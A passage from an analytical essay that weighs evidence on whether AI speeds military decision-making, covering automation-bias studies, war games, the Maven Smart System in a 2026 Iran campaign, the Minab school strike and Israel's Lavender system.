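An officer can save time by using AI software well or by not checking its advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) examines how readily people accept a machine's advice. It draws on a survey of about 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults.

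The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds without a time limit, then ten rounds in which they could see only part of the aircraft and had a limit of either ten or seven seconds. In most of these ten rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the adviser had finished its testing and training, and whether the advice was right.

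A single index combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after advice from AI. The chance rose to 25 per cent as scores increased, then fell to 16 per cent at the highest scores. This finding partly supports Horowitz's three-stage sequence.

The evidence for over-reliance is weaker than the curve suggests, because the curve counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, and switching can be sensible. In practice, people identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five correctly, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests.

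Horowitz and Kahn's experiment can't isolate the effect of haste. People switched their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined tighter conditions with better-hidden aircraft. The researchers also recorded whether people changed their answers, but not how long they thought about the advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. This time they separated good advice from bad, using the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer. The cadets followed wrong advice from AI in 3.9 per cent of these trials and the public in 9 per cent, but only about half of the trials involved wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated chance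 of about 8 per cent of following it, compared with 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

Training may explain the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. But the cadets were also much better at the task to begin with, and they took the test in 2025, after chatbots had become common, while the public took it in 2022. Students answering a twelve-minute survey also have less at stake than officers in a war.

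Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 per cent is probably too high. The number of trials roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the figure counts people as rejecting advice even when it matched their first answer and they kept that answer.

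Over-reliance matters to the dispute about speed because accepting a wrong answer takes the same few seconds as accepting a right one. For example, an officer might use software that is right 80 per cent of the time and need five minutes to check each recommendation. If checking corrects half the errors, the officer is right 90 per cent of the time. An officer who approves everything is right only 80 per cent of the time but finishes almost at once. If only time is measured, approving everything looks like a great improvement, as do the shortened reviews in the targeting example above.

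Distrust can also waste time, if people redo work that the software has done correctly, but it doesn't always make them slow. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded correct data from their ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner within minutes of detecting it.

### War games

War games can put people in a crisis, which neither the surveys nor the DASH experiments do. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes a game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players chose how much autonomy to give their forces and used those choices to signal resolve.

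This game provides some of the most direct support from human players for Horowitz's and Johnson's warnings. But it was a single game with no slower version for comparison, and its scenario assumed the machines' speed. The researchers also didn't randomly assign which players would delegate more to machines, so they couldn't separate the effect of speed from the effect of the players' own boldness. Wong and colleagues recommended running more scenarios.

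In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), another RAND team, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, ran two games about combat between companies of soldiers. They adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated vehicles, fully autonomous ones and vehicles with AI to help their crews understand the situation. The researchers used the game's rules and statistics to set any difference in how well the vehicles fought, so such a game can show how players use a faster weapon, but not whether the weapon would be faster in combat.

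Games that compare people with AI usually address a question other than whether AI speeds up decisions. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the behaviour of human experts and language models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Games played entirely by language models measure the models' choices, not how long a human staff takes to decide. In games reported in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), for example, two nuclear powers avoided war even after the stakes had risen.

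*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) is the largest of these studies with human players. Its 580 players formed the cabinets of a fictional state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disable the rival's nuclear command system, and whether the team's own command system was vulnerable. They did not vary the time available, and AI was not the subject. The Hoover Institution's *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative* describes the series as designed to study how cyber operations affect nuclear stability.

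Even so, the results are relevant to one step in Horowitz's argument. Fear about a vulnerable command system encouraged some players to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it, though it did not give players an immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Schneider and colleagues thought overconfidence in the cyber weapon was the greater danger, because it led players to attack the other side's nuclear forces more aggressively. Still, frightened governments may well take the precautions that Horowitz fears, although the fear in these games came from a threat to the command system, not from the speed of the enemy's forces. The same design could test speed directly by giving some teams twenty minutes to respond to a missile warning and others twenty-five.

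## What AI targeting systems in use show

The Maven Smart System is the best-known decision-support system in the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over most of the work. Maven matters to the dispute about speed because American forces have used it in a large war, while exercises such as DASH can only imitate wartime conditions.

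### How Maven works

Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search the pictures and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. Once a user selects a target, Maven uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result.

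People review targets at several points before a strike. Analysts check the labels that the models assign. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) explain in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that American doctrine also requires positive identification of the target, an estimate of civilian damage and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. These rules do not specify how long each check should take.

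Maven also includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but accounts of its role differ. Kane and Chaudhry say that Central Command used it to generate and prioritise targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes it as an interface that helps people work with Maven's other models and does not itself recommend targets.

Much of the time Maven saves is time that analysts used to spend collecting data rather than making judgments. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that is roughly right, software that did all the gathering could let an analyst handle about thirty times as many cases without thinking any less about each one. But Cukor was describing analysts' work, and the delays that Goldfarb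 and Lindsay expect come largely from commanders, lawyers and allies who have to agree.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most quoted figure about Maven comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that 20 people in the corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

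This measures the labour needed, not the time taken. The assessment that CSIS quotes says the corps could "match the performance" of the 2003 cell for time-critical targets, which it says is widely regarded as the most efficient in American history. A team that matches a larger one with a hundredth of the staff is a hundred times as productive per person, but it may take just as long over each target.

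The comparison is also rough. The corps achieved its result in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which CSIS dates to 2023 and 2024, while the 2003 cell was working in a real war. CSIS says the older cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, which leaves it unclear how many of them worked only on targeting. Even a twenty-to-one reduction in staff would be very large, but the staffing figures don't show that targeting became a hundred times faster.

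Kane and Chaudhry report that, as of 2024, Maven correctly identified objects 60 per cent of the time in the corps's evaluations, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven has changed a great deal since then, and the Pentagon has no independent system for measuring whether the gap has closed.

### Operation Epic Fury

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and carried out about 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

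These figures measure throughput, and even throughput is hard to compare with that of earlier wars. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first comparison implies that American forces could hit about 100 targets a day before Maven, while the second implies that they hit closer to 500 a day in 2003. Strike counts also differ from target counts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report, quotes an Israeli count of more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets.

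The first day's total shows how fast American forces could carry out an existing plan, but it gives little evidence of how long it took to choose a target. According to the same report, the two militaries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites beforehand, and the United States had been developing plans and targets for decades. Planners added hundreds more locations in the last few weeks before the war. Maven proposed targets, supplied coordinates and set priorities during this planning, so some of AI's contribution came before the first strike.

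The pace later fell. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, the twelfth day, or about 460 a day. Over the full 38 days, the average was about 340 strikes a day. Shortages of aircraft, weapons or worthwhile targets could explain the decline, but a decline would also be expected if the prepared list accounted for much of the opening burst.

On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools could reduce processes that used to take hours, and sometimes days, to seconds, and that people would always make the final decision to shoot. His examples were about sifting data, and he didn't say how long people took to make that decision. The drafting times from DASH also left out the commander's choice.

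The Pentagon's goal for Maven also doesn't show how much time officers would have for each decision. Kane and Chaudhry report that intelligence officials want to use the system to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour. If 100 officers shared that work equally, each would have six minutes per decision. With 1,000 officers, each would have an hour. The goal could allow careful review or make it impossible, depending on the number of reviewers.

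Fast targeting did not produce a quick political result. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son succeeded him and the fighting continued beyond the 38-day count. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, found no conclusive outcome nearly nine months after the war began. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

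By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Faster targeting is of little use to a commander when few worthwhile targets remain. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

This outcome fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's doubt that faster operations make wars more decisive. It doesn't show that AI slowed anyone's decisions, and we can't know whether the war would have gone better or worse without Maven. It is also a poor test of Horowitz's and Johnson's warnings about nuclear escalation, because two governments started the war deliberately, against a country without nuclear weapons.

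### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. Video from the area appears to show a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires and neither Israel nor Iran has.

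In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its inquiry into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not done so in late November. Most public information about the case comes from unnamed officials and others familiar with it.

Their accounts agree that the target data was out of date. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report published by KSL, says Central Command created the coordinates from old information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

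An American analyst flagged the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Nobody saw the note because the military's systems weren't connected. CNN's sources similarly said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes but that the findings never reached the target database.

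There should also have been human checks shortly before the attack. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the base as a deliberate target, meaning planners choose it in advance. Military lawyers scrutinise the list of such targets, and reviewers normally look at each one again in the last 24 to 48 hours. But a reviewer who had no older photograph to compare with the current one would have had little reason to doubt the label.

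Defense One concludes that Maven let the targeting process move faster than people could validate it. Three people familiar with American vetting told the Washington Post that the campaign's speed and scale may have kept older targets from being reviewed again. The most damaging account is CNN's, relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The target-development software contained alerts about old intelligence, and three sources said that officials repeatedly ignored warnings to recheck it, for the sake of "expediency".

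If these accounts are right, the strike supports one part of Horowitz's argument, that a faster campaign gives people less time to catch a mistake. But a campaign can be rushed for reasons other than AI, such as a fixed date for the attack or a wish to surprise the enemy.

Albergotti's sources instead blame the people who compiled and maintained the target list. On this view, the bad record could have led to the same strike in a much slower campaign. Armed forces made such mistakes long before Maven, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. This explanation supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that AI depends on good data and on organisations that can supply it.

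Both explanations can be true, because they concern different failures. Haste in February 2026 could explain why the last people able to catch the error missed it, but not why a record had been wrong for a decade or why nobody acted on a note from 2019. The reports give more detail about the bad record than about the final review, so the case for the bad-data explanation is currently stronger.

AI's role remains unproven. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that a human mistake was more likely. Kane and Chaudhry also see no sign of a discrete AI mistake, but O'Connor cites media reports that list over-reliance on AI among the causes. Even if AI didn't choose the school, it could have contributed by helping planners prepare more targets than reviewers could properly check. To establish that, the inquiry would need to show whether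 Maven proposed or ranked the building, who last reviewed it and how long they took.

A single disaster can't show whether Maven makes errors more or less common. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that it has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The death count alone can't settle the question, because a campaign with more strikes may kill more civilians even if each strike is more accurate. Kane and Chaudhry point out that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in Iran were correct. Without that number, it's impossible to know whether American forces sacrificed accuracy for speed.

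### Lavender and the twenty-second review

The clearest allegation that an army shortened human review concerns Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza. Kane and Chaudhry summarise an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. The investigation reported that Lavender flagged some 37,000 people as suspected militants, that officers put its error rate at about 10 per cent, and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision to kill.

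The Israeli military disputes parts of this reporting. It said in 2024 that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from officers' accounts, not published records, so it may be more accurate for some reviewers or periods than for others.

If the reported numbers are right, a 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged. Reviewing everyone on the list once would have taken about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. Sixty people could have finished the longer reviews in five or six working weeks. A large army could have spared the staff for this, so the software's speed did not by itself force anyone to decide in 20 seconds. Commanders would have had to decide that quick approval was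 good enough, or that the delay was unacceptable.

The allegation fits poorly with Goldfarb and Lindsay's prediction of slower wars. If +972's account is accurate, Lavender produced thousands of cases that called for judgment, and the army applied very little to each. Automation bias would make such cursory review easier. But the report doesn't show how long Israeli officers spent on similar decisions before Lavender, so we can't infer from it how much time the system saved.

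### Why air tasking still takes three days

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's study is mostly about military work that AI has not yet sped up. Their main example is the air tasking cycle, which turns a commander's guidance into a day's flying orders. The cycle takes 72 hours, and three or four days can pass between the guidance and the strike. This timeline dates from the Vietnam War, and a 2024 Air Force manual still uses it.

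| Planning stage | Hours before the flying day | Length in hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| Setting objectives | 72 to 60 | 12 |
| Choosing and ranking targets | 60 to 36 | 24 |
| Matching weapons and aircraft to targets | 48 to 18 | 30 |
| Writing and sending the orders | 18 to 12 | 6 |

A slow cycle like this can still produce many strikes, because headquarters starts a new cycle each day, before earlier ones have finished. Epic Fury averaged 340 strikes a day. If all of them had gone through this cycle, planners would have had about 1,000 strikes in preparation at any time, and each would still have taken three days.

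The process is slow to adapt when priorities change. Planners lock the target list 36 hours before the flying day, and adding a target after that can mean reassigning aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers throughout the plan. Commanders keep a few aircraft on alert for unexpected targets, but not enough to handle dozens of them. General Tommy Franks grew frustrated with these delays during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to a first-hand account in the study.

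The study argues that software could do much of this work. Delivery companies already use algorithms to assign packages to vehicles, and assigning weapons to aircraft is a similar mathematical problem. A computer could draft a schedule in minutes. With human review and revision, the job might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18.

The main obstacle is that much of the data about America's own forces sits in individual units' spreadsheets and slides. Suppose a target requires four cruise missiles, and a squadron has two aircraft that can carry two each. The software can find the aircraft and two free pilots. But without the squadron's training records, it can't determine whether those pilots are qualified to fire that missile, so somebody has to ask. Units are often reluctant to share such records because they worry that others will misread them, and the Pentagon has been trying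 to get them to share data for twenty years.

This agrees with Goldfarb and Lindsay's emphasis on data and organisation, but it supports their prediction of slower decisions less strongly. The 72-hour cycle is decades older than Maven, so AI did not create the delay. Much of the time is spent copying, checking and reconciling documents, work that software could reduce without affecting the hardest judgments.

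The three stages that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco hope to speed up overlap, and together they take 48 of the 72 hours. Even if software cut those stages to nothing, 24 hours would remain, with 12 for setting objectives and 12 between the orders and the start of the flying day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that when software speeds up the rest of the process, leaders may underestimate how much time and how many people the remaining judgments need.
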